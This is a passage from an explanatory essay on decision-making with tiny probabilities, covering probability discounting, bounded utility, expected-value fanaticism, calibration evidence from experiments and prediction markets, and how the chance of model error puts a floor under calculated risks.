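A person who ignores risks below a cutoff can be led into a large risk in small steps. Suppose a dealer will draw one ball from an urn of a million numbered balls. The dealer pays a player a penny for each number the player accepts, but the player must pay £1 million if the dealer draws an accepted number. Each number adds a one-in-a-million risk, so a player who ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 and judges each offer separately accepts every time. After a thousand offers, the player has £10 and a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing £1 million, an expected loss of £1,000.

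The dealer now offers to cancel the whole list for £100. The risk on the list is above the cutoff, so the discounter pays. They are back where they started but £90 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the process.

In 2016 the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised this type of objection to Smith's view. He argued that people who ignore small probabilities must either accept arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards or violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some cases.

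Discounters can reply that the cutoff should apply to the dealer's whole list of offers. That stops the cycle, but it gives strange prices. The first 99 numbers together have a probability just below 1 in 10,000, so the discounter still accepts 99p to take on an expected loss of £99. The hundredth brings the risk up to the cutoff, and the discounter wants at least £100 for that number.

This reply also needs a rule about which risks belong together. Suppose each car trip without a seat belt adds a one-in-four-million risk of death. The driver can ignore that on any one trip, but over 50,000 trips the added risk is about 1.2%. Grouping the trips is sensible, but a person who grouped every risk of death in their life could ignore none of them, because the total is 100%. The cutoff gives very little guidance until somebody has chosen the groups, and choosing them requires the judgment about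 what matters that the cutoff was supposed to replace.

Risks can also be spread across people. In 2020 the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson objected that such a rule can require people to ignore the certain death of a person. If a factory's emissions will kill exactly one of a million residents, chosen at random, each resident's risk is one in a million, but the factory's owner knows that somebody will die. Here, too, a discounter can consider the residents' combined risk. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she uses discounting as a defense against the mugger but denies that it is a good reason to disregard what people do for distant generations. Although one donor's chance of making a difference may be tiny, the combined chance for a million donors is much larger.

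### Which outcomes fall below the line

Another problem with the simplest version of discounting is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely someone describes it. Beckstead and Thomas consider a 1/2 chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below any cutoff. A discounter who lists these ways separately ignores them all and gives the chance no value.

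Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff can make a person choose an option that sometimes pays less than the alternative and never pays more. Suppose ticket A pays £100 with a probability of 1 in 8,000. Ticket B wins in the same cases, but a coin toss then decides whether it pays £200 or £201. If the cutoff is 1 in 10,000, A is worth 1.25p. B's two prizes each have a probability of 1 in 16,000, so the person ignores both, values B at nothing and chooses A.

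Monton suggested adding dominance reasoning to the theory. But if B costs a hundredth of a penny, it no longer dominates A, and the discounter goes back to choosing A.

Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, tail discounting, before criticizing it. A person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extremes at both ends, each with a total probability below the cutoff. The person then compares expected values over the remaining outcomes and uses the extremes only to break ties. Prizes of £200 and £201 are no longer judged separately, and B beats A. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the St Petersburg game is worth between £13 and £14.

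The cutoff still draws a sharp line between nearly equal probabilities. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives that falls just below it is no better than a chance of creating one life that is a trillionth of a percent more likely and falls just above it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists other implausible results of excluding improbable possibilities. Someone who excludes them becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same probability. They also refuse any bet on the excluded possibility, however good the odds.

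A fixed threshold is especially hard to defend when the stakes differ enormously. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, compare a reactor that might kill ten people in a meltdown with one that might kill ten billion. They think weaker evidence should be enough to justify precautions in the second case. Risk analysts call ignoring very unlikely threats the *de minimis* principle, and the example counts against any version that uses the same threshold for both reactors. But if the threshold falls as the stakes rise, the mugger can promise enough to bring it below the probability that he will deliver, and the discounter then has to take his offer into account.

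Defenders have looked for a less arbitrary line. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that very small probabilities violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but acknowledges that its cutoff is still somewhat arbitrary. Another approach, which the survey essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* calls knowledge-based discounting, relies on what a person knows instead of a numerical cutoff. A person could ignore the mugger because they know he has no magical powers, yet consider a lottery ticket with far worse odds because they don't know that it will lose. This fits what most people say about the two cases, but it makes decisions depend on disputes about knowledge, such as the one over the tunnelling marble.

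Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting, including tail discounting, either recommends gambles like Pascal's or produces cyclic preferences, in which a person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. This is true even if the cutoff varies with the context. Cyclic preferences allowed the dealer with the urn to take £90 from the discounter.

### The devil's trades

Theories other than discounting also have trouble with a sequence of small steps. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for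 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 10^−21, and dies that night.

They prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure reward, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite reward is large enough to make the gamble better.
- **Timidity.** In some cases, however strictly one defines a small change, no increase in a reward can make up for a small drop in its probability.
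- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof starts with a sure reward. If timidity is false, some larger reward always makes up for a slightly lower probability, so a chain of improvements can lead from the sure reward to a prospect with any probability above zero. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect in the chain is better than the first, so recklessness is true.

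A tail discounter with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 takes the first 9,205 trades and rejects the next, because it would bring the probability of surviving the night below the cutoff. By then they have a 99.99% chance of dying that night. Discounting therefore avoids only the last part of the devil's trap, and a higher cutoff would mean ignoring risks that nobody should ignore.

### Limiting how much an outcome can be worth

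Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Utility needn't be proportional to money or years. If utility has an upper limit, the theory is timid, and it recommends refusing the devil's offers much earlier.

Suppose the utility of y happy years is y/(y + 100). This is 0.5 for 100 years and 0.99 for 10,000, and it never reaches 1.

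| Trades accepted | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9939 |

This person stops after five trades with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. They also keep their wallet, because a 10^−16 chance of whatever the mugger promises is worth at most 10^−16 to them, while one happy day is worth about 0.00003. Every version of the St Petersburg game has a finite value to them. Beckstead and Thomas credit Karl Menger, writing in 1934, with the observation that any utility without an upper limit allows a version with infinite value, so Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility wasn't enough to rule out infinite values.

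Unlike discounting, this approach counts every probability in proportion, so it needs no line between outcomes and doesn't lead to cycles or violations of dominance. Its costs appear near the limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone for whom 10^10 happy years are already close to the best possible. They offer a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
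| B | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra 10^80 years add almost nothing to this person's utility, so an extra second of misery can outweigh them and make A better. The coin is fair, so this odd result doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

If the total value of lives has an upper limit, the value of one more life can depend on how many people have already lived. Suppose the utility of a world with n good lives is n/(n + 10 billion). One more life then adds about 169 times as much in an empty world as in a world where 120 billion people have already lived. Someone deciding whether to help a stranger would need to know how many people had ever lived, including those in distant galaxies. Wilkinson calls this kind of problem the Egyptology Objection, because the right decision today could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

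Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, total utility is already near its upper bound, so helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the past was terrible, could therefore be better than one that helps everyone if the past was good. Bounded utility avoids Pascal's mugging, but a far-fetched possibility can still determine which policy is better.

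Bounded utility is much more convincing for choices about one's own life than for choices about other people's. A person's millionth happy year plausibly adds less to their life than the first, but it's less plausible that a stranger's life is worth less because many others have gone well.

### Following expected value

The remaining option is to accept recklessness, which Wilkinson calls Fanaticism. In his example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One would certainly save a life by distributing mosquito nets. The other researches how to run minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, but argues that rejecting Fanaticism is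 worse.

One of his arguments starts with a person who would rather save one life for certain than have a tiny chance, say 10^−16, of saving any number of lives, however large. He then asks whether there is a smaller certain benefit, such as curing one headache, that they would give up for the same tiny chance of a large enough reward.

If there is, the person's choices depend on scale. They take the gamble when a headache is at stake but refuse it when a life is, although the values in the second choice are those in the first multiplied by a single number. Wilkinson thinks that an extra unit of moral value is worth the same at any scale, so the choice shouldn't change.

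If a person thinks that no reward at a probability of 10^−16 is better than even a trivial benefit for certain, then there must be two nearby probabilities between 10^−16 and 1 such that, for that person, saving 10^80 lives at the lower one is no better than curing a headache at the higher one. The two probabilities can be as close together as anyone likes, so the person's choices depend on differences in probability that nobody could measure.

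Defenders of bounded utility accept the first result, which follows from the limit itself. Cutoffs lead to the second.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject Fanaticism must often refuse to rank two gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither this argument nor another from Beckstead and Thomas persuasive. The St Petersburg game shows that people with unlimited values can't follow Wilkinson's principle either. Suppose such a person holds a ticket for one game, A, and could exchange it for a ticket for a separate game, B. If they learned what A would pay, it would be a finite sum, and they would gladly pay a fee to swap it for B. They know this in advance, so by Wilkinson's principle they should prefer B now. But the same reasoning applies if they learn what B would pay, so they should also prefer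 A, and they can't do both.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that a more general version of this problem arises for any reckless theory. They construct a gamble like the St Petersburg game that is, by the theory's standards, better than every prize it could give. The only way to avoid this is to deny that an option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens, and that principle is even harder to give up.

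Cromwell's rule makes the situation worse when infinite rewards are possible. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward to any sure thing, so they must also prefer the same chance of an infinite reward. The rule also stops them from dismissing such rewards as impossible. Barrett concludes that a fanatic would in practice spend their time looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. The mosquito nets would matter to them only if they affected that probability.

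Some philosophers have looked for reasons to maximize expected value that don't apply to these cases. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want the option with the highest expected value to be chosen in every decision of a long series. This is convincing for ordinary risks, which average out over a lifetime. But it gives Pascal little reason to accept the mugger's offer, because he would need roughly 10^16 encounters before he could expect one promise to come true.

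Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) relies on a weaker principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability of reaching some. Almost everyone accepts that the dominant option is better. By itself, the principle settles few choices. For example, neither a 1/2 chance of gaining 3 units nor a sure gain of 1 dominates the other, because the sure gain is more likely to reach 1 and the gamble is more likely to reach 3.

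The result changes if the person cares about the total value in the world and is very uncertain about the rest of it. Suppose the rest is equally likely to have any value from −1,000 to 1,000. A sure gain of one unit raises the probability of reaching a given total in the middle of the range by 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The gamble raises it by 1/2 × 3/2,000, or 0.00075, so it is better at all those totals. If the distribution instead trails off slowly enough at both ends, the gamble can be better at every total and so dominate the sure gain.

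A 10^−16 chance of 10^18 units raises the probability of reaching any given total by at most 10^−16, while one sure unit raises it by 0.0005 for totals in the middle of the range. The mugger's offer therefore doesn't stochastically dominate keeping the wallet. If stochastic dominance is the only requirement, a person must take many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value but may turn down the mugger.

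In a later paper, *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that the intuition against long shots can't be satisfied in full generality. According to a summary of the paper, he recommends a middle position called permissivism, on which a person's preferences are incomplete and neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. On this view, Pascal makes no mistake whether he keeps his wallet or hands it over.

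## Judging tiny probabilities and allowing for error in the model

Pascal gave the mugger's promise a credence of 10^−16, which made an offer of 10^18 happy days worth 100 days in expectation. At a credence of 10^−20, the same offer would have been worth about 14 minutes, and he would have kept his wallet. Most people would call the promise "practically impossible" at either credence, and it isn't obvious that anyone can tell the two apart.

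### How often people are right when they are almost sure

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested extreme confidence in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). In one experiment, people chose which of two causes of death, such as homicide and suicide, killed more Americans. They then gave the odds that they were right, with no upper limit. At low odds they did well, and when they said 3 to 1, they were right 71% of the time, close to the 75% those odds imply. At higher odds, they were wrong much more often than the odds implied.

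| Odds stated | Share right if the odds were accurate | Share actually right | Odds that match the actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 99.9999% or more | 90% | 9 to 1 |

People were right more often when they gave higher odds. But the stated odds in the table rise 10,000-fold, while the odds justified by people's accuracy rise about threefold. Another group was still overconfident after the researchers explained odds more thoroughly, and people were willing to stake money on their answers.

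These were ordinary people answering unfamiliar questions, some of which were misleading because newspapers report homicides more often than suicides. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, who all get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. Feedback is a plausible explanation, but people can get it only on events that happen often enough to learn from.

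Suppose a forecaster gives each of 3,000 events a one-in-a-thousand chance and none of them happens. If those probabilities were right, the chance of seeing no events would be about 5%, so the record is fairly good evidence that the true rate was no higher than one in a thousand. Equally strong evidence for a one-in-a-billion claim would take three billion forecasts. A forecaster who made ten forecasts a day for 50 years without a miss could show only that their error rate was probably below about 1 in 61,000. A good record at moderate probabilities doesn't show that a forecaster's tiny probabilities are reliable, because, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains, forecasts can be calibrated overall and still be unreliable for extreme events.

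How a question is asked can also greatly change the small probabilities people give. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability that humanity would be extinct by 2100 was 5%. The researchers later gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the later answers and the percentage scale may have raised the earlier ones, so neither figure is a good guide to what these people believed.

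People can distinguish between kinds of events even when they consider them all extremely unlikely. *Shades of Zero* (2025) asked 50 Americans to rate on a slider how likely various events were, some of them impossible and others inconceivable, such as baking a cake inside a sigh. The ratings for both kinds were close to zero and indistinguishable, but people in another experiment easily sorted the events into the two kinds. This fits Easwaran's suggestion that something other than a numerical credence can separate a remote possibility from a contradiction.

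### Evidence from prediction markets

Prediction markets provide the largest recent body of extreme forecasts. On Polymarket, traders buy tokens that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 2 cents is roughly a forecast of 2%. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) compares the price of each purchase with what the token eventually paid, using about 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026.

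Buyers spent $273.6 million on tokens priced below 10 cents and lost 19.35% of it, or 0.23 cents per token. The average token therefore cost about 1.2 cents, and about 0.96% of them paid out, so the prices were too high by about a quarter of a percentage point. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%, which corresponds to a payout rate between about 0.6% and 1.3%. The interval is wide despite the many trades because everyone who bets on the same outcome wins or loses together.

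For cheap tokens, even the direction of the error depends on how one averages. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each market equal weight instead of each token, cheap tokens paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Tokens bought at 90 cents or more paid out more often than their prices implied by 0.27 points with markets weighted equally and by 0.82 points with all purchases pooled.

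Other markets show different patterns. Qiu and Qiu's *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) found that in the last 12 hours of markets on the day's highest temperature, traders overpaid for near-certain outcomes by nearly ten times as much as for unlikely ones. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that earlier research found unlikely outcomes overpriced across 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, another prediction market, but underpriced in betting on baseball and ice hockey.

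A wrong price doesn't prove that traders misjudged a probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) lists risk preferences, unequal information and market rules as alternative explanations. For example, someone who bets against a 1-cent token may have to deposit 99 cents to earn one, and may not bother even if they know the token is overpriced. The deposit requirement can't be the whole explanation on Polymarket, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on cheap tokens were no smaller in events where traders can use one deposit for several outcomes.

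The market evidence shows that crowds with money at stake can keep their average error below one percentage point for unlikely events. That is good accuracy for a forecast of 5%, but even an error of a quarter of a point is 250 times as large as a probability of one in 100,000. The narrowest price bands in the study were one cent wide, so the results can't show whether traders distinguish one in a thousand from one in a billion.

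### How small probabilities count in choices

When someone else supplies the probability, people still have to decide how much it should matter. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured this in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The typical student valued a 1% chance of $200 as highly as $10 for certain, five times its expected value. Tversky and Kahneman summarized the choices with a curve that turns a probability p into a decision weight w(p), the amount by which the outcome counts:

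w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For gains, the value of γ that fitted best was 0.61. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability.

| Stated probability | Decision weight for gains |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 97.7% |

The curve gives one in a billion a weight of about 3 in a million. One in a thousand is a million times as probable but gets only about 4,500 times the weight. Both weights are extrapolations, because none of the gambles in the experiment had a probability below 1%, so they shouldn't be taken as measurements of how people treat such small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky had already warned in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people find extreme probabilities hard to understand and either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight.

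People who learn about a risk from experience tend to make the opposite mistake. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered students a choice between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. The gamble was chosen by 48% of those who read a description of the options, but by only 20% of those who learned about them by drawing cards from two decks on a computer as often as they liked before choosing. In another problem, the choice was between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, so the rare event was getting nothing. This time 36% chose the gamble after reading a description, compared with 88% after drawing cards.

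One reason is that the students typically drew only about 15 cards in all. Someone who draws seven cards from a deck with a 10% chance of a prize has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize. Rarer events are much easier to miss. A person can take a one-in-a-thousand risk a thousand times and still have a 37% chance of never seeing it go wrong. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to their latest draws.

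Buffon's man of 56 doesn't fear dying in the next 24 hours, but Gibbon's lottery, with about the same odds, seems alarming. This is partly because the man has lived through every day so far but knows the lottery only from a description.

People also value removing a risk completely more than reducing it by the same amount. Kahneman and Tversky credit the economist Richard Zeckhauser with an example about Russian roulette. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a revolver than to reduce the number from four to three, although each change cuts the risk of death by one sixth. On the weighting curve, reducing a chance from 0.1% to zero lowers its weight by 1.4 percentage points, while reducing it from 50.1% to 50% lowers its weight by only about 0.05.

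In *Attitudes toward Managing Hazardous Waste* (1993), Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther found that some people prefer eliminating one risk entirely to preventing more harm overall. They described two waste sites, one causing eight cancer cases a year and the other four. Two of the cleanup plans prevented six cases in total, while another prevented only five but left the second site with none. Of the people surveyed, 42% ranked the plan that prevented five cases above at least one of the plans that prevented six.

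Paying extra to eliminate a risk can be reasonable, because a completely clean site needs no further monitoring and residents can stop worrying about it. But under Cromwell's rule nobody should be certain that the site is clean, so a cleanup can at most justify a very low credence that it is still contaminated. Someone who pays a large premium for zero risk may be paying only to have the site described that way.

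### When the argument itself may be wrong

People work out the odds of a lottery by counting the possible draws. If six numbers are drawn from 49, a ticket has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot. This figure is reliable even though nobody could sense the difference between it and 1 in 10 million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, repeat Yudkowsky's observation that nobody could run lotteries if people couldn't predict probabilities below one in a million. So people can calculate probabilities that are far too small to judge directly, but the results are reliable only if the calculation is right.

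Ord and colleagues consider a scientific report that calculates the probability of a catastrophe. Let X be the claim that the catastrophe happens and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X|A), the confidence inside the argument. A reader needs P(X), the confidence outside it:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the report calculates one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it did. Then:

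P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

The reader's credence should be about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. It would be almost the same if the report had calculated 10^−40.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, make mistakes in about 1% to 2% of drug doses.

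"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, because some of the software used Imperial units and the rest used metric.

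The more steps an argument has, the more chances there are for such mistakes. When the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, was new, physicists calculated that the probability of it producing matter that would destroy the Earth was below 2 × 10^−9 per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

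Ord and colleagues agree that allowing for error should sometimes lower a probability, but argue that when the calculated figure is extremely low, almost any other figure is higher. They also explain that adding a second argument with different weaknesses reduces the chance that a flaw undermines the conclusion, though it doesn't eliminate it, because both arguments would have to fail. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator near Geneva, combined three arguments in this way: any black holes would evaporate, they would probably be harmless to Earth even if they didn't, and dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous.

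They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the probability is 0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6, or about 10^−7, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### What remains if the argument fails

The weakest point of the method is P(X|not-A). A flaw in an argument for safety only returns the reader to whatever they should have believed without the argument, and the catastrophe may still be extremely unlikely. The table shows how much P(X|not-A) affects the result if the argument gives a probability of 10^−9 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed.

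| Probability of X if the argument is flawed | Overall probability of X |
|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 1.0 × 10^−5 |
| 10^−3 | 1.0 × 10^−6 |
| 10^−6 | 2.0 × 10^−9 |
| 10^−9 | 1.0 × 10^−9 |

For example, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the New York collider's safety argument after the collider had run for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however common such disasters are. When they corrected for this, they estimated the risk at below 10^−12 per year, which was lower than the earlier estimate and still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe.

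Ord and colleagues were more worried about the LHC. If a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and no one would accept more than 1,000 expected deaths, its probability has to be below about 1.5 × 10^−7. Even if the safety study had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a number that low. A critic can answer that there was no argument for a higher one either, since a dangerous black hole requires several speculative claims about physics to be true together. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, an author of the safety study, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No one is confident enough in the physics to justify that as an overall credence, but the right figure could still have been far below one in a million.

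The method replaces one tiny probability with two that are larger but harder to estimate. People usually have to rely on unaided judgment to estimate the probability of X if the argument fails, and they do this badly. The formula is much more useful for showing that a calculated probability is too low than for finding the correct one.

Ord and colleagues accept that the probability of disaster if a safety argument is wrong depends on the case. Otherwise their method might forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel. Exact cancellation is suspiciously convenient here, as Barrett said about infinite rewards. A simpler reply is that without a mechanism the probability is far too small to matter either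 way.

### The marble and the table

Both points apply to the claim that a marble placed on a table won't pass through it. The calculation for a 5 g marble and a 10 cm ridge gave a chance of about 10^(−1.8 × 10^31), and a similar calculation for a table would give a comparably small one. That figure is the chance according to quantum mechanics and a simple model of the marble. To adopt it as a credence, a person would have to be even more certain that the theory, the model and the arithmetic were right, which nobody could be.

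Suppose they think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is seriously wrong. That alone hardly affects the conclusion, because most mistakes would only replace one extremely small number with another. Even if the exponent were a million times too large, the chance would still be about 10^(−1.8 × 10^25). The mistake would matter only if marbles in fact passed through tables fairly often.

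Good evidence that doesn't depend on quantum mechanics also counts against an object passing through a table. If 8 billion people each put ten things down on a surface every day, they do so about 9 × 10^14 times in 30 years. There is no well-attested case of an object passing through. If people would recognize every case, the chance per occasion is probably below about 3 × 10^−15. But most people who saw it would assume they had missed the table. If only one case in a thousand would convince anybody, the limit rises to about 3 × 10^−12. Multiplying this by the one-in-a-thousand chance that the quantum-mechanical calculation is wrong gives about 3 × 10^−15.

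This is a rough upper limit, and the argument for it could be mistaken. But it is a far more sensible credence than one with 10^31 zeros after the decimal point, and the marble is still practically certain to stay on the table. Ignoring the risk to gain a penny would be a mistake only if the possible loss were more than about £3 trillion.

### Whether there is a floor

There can't be a universal level, such as one in a billion, below which credences mean nothing. A shuffled pack of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, and at most a billion of them could each have a probability of at least one in a billion.

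The chance that a model is wrong doesn't always set a floor on the probabilities it gives. A lottery ticket may have a calculated 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning when there might be a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody has rigged the draw. If the cheat is a stranger who is equally likely to have picked any combination, the ticket is about as likely to win a rigged draw as a fair one. But if the ticket belongs to a lottery official's cousin, the calculated figure may be far too low.

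A calculated probability gives little information once it falls well below P(not-A) × P(X|not-A), the probability that the argument is flawed and the event happens. This floor depends on the claim. It was one in a million for the catastrophe in the report and no more than about 3 × 10^−15 for the marble, and it may be lower still for a particular order of a shuffled pack.

Odds from unaided judgment become uninformative much sooner. In the 1977 experiment, people who gave odds of a million to one should have given 9 to 1. A person with years of feedback can do much better, but someone making ten forecasts a day would need more than 80 years to build a record that supports even a probability of one in 100,000. Anyone who publishes a much smaller figure should therefore give the calculation behind it, and separately estimate how likely the calculation is to be wrong and how likely the event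 would be in that case.
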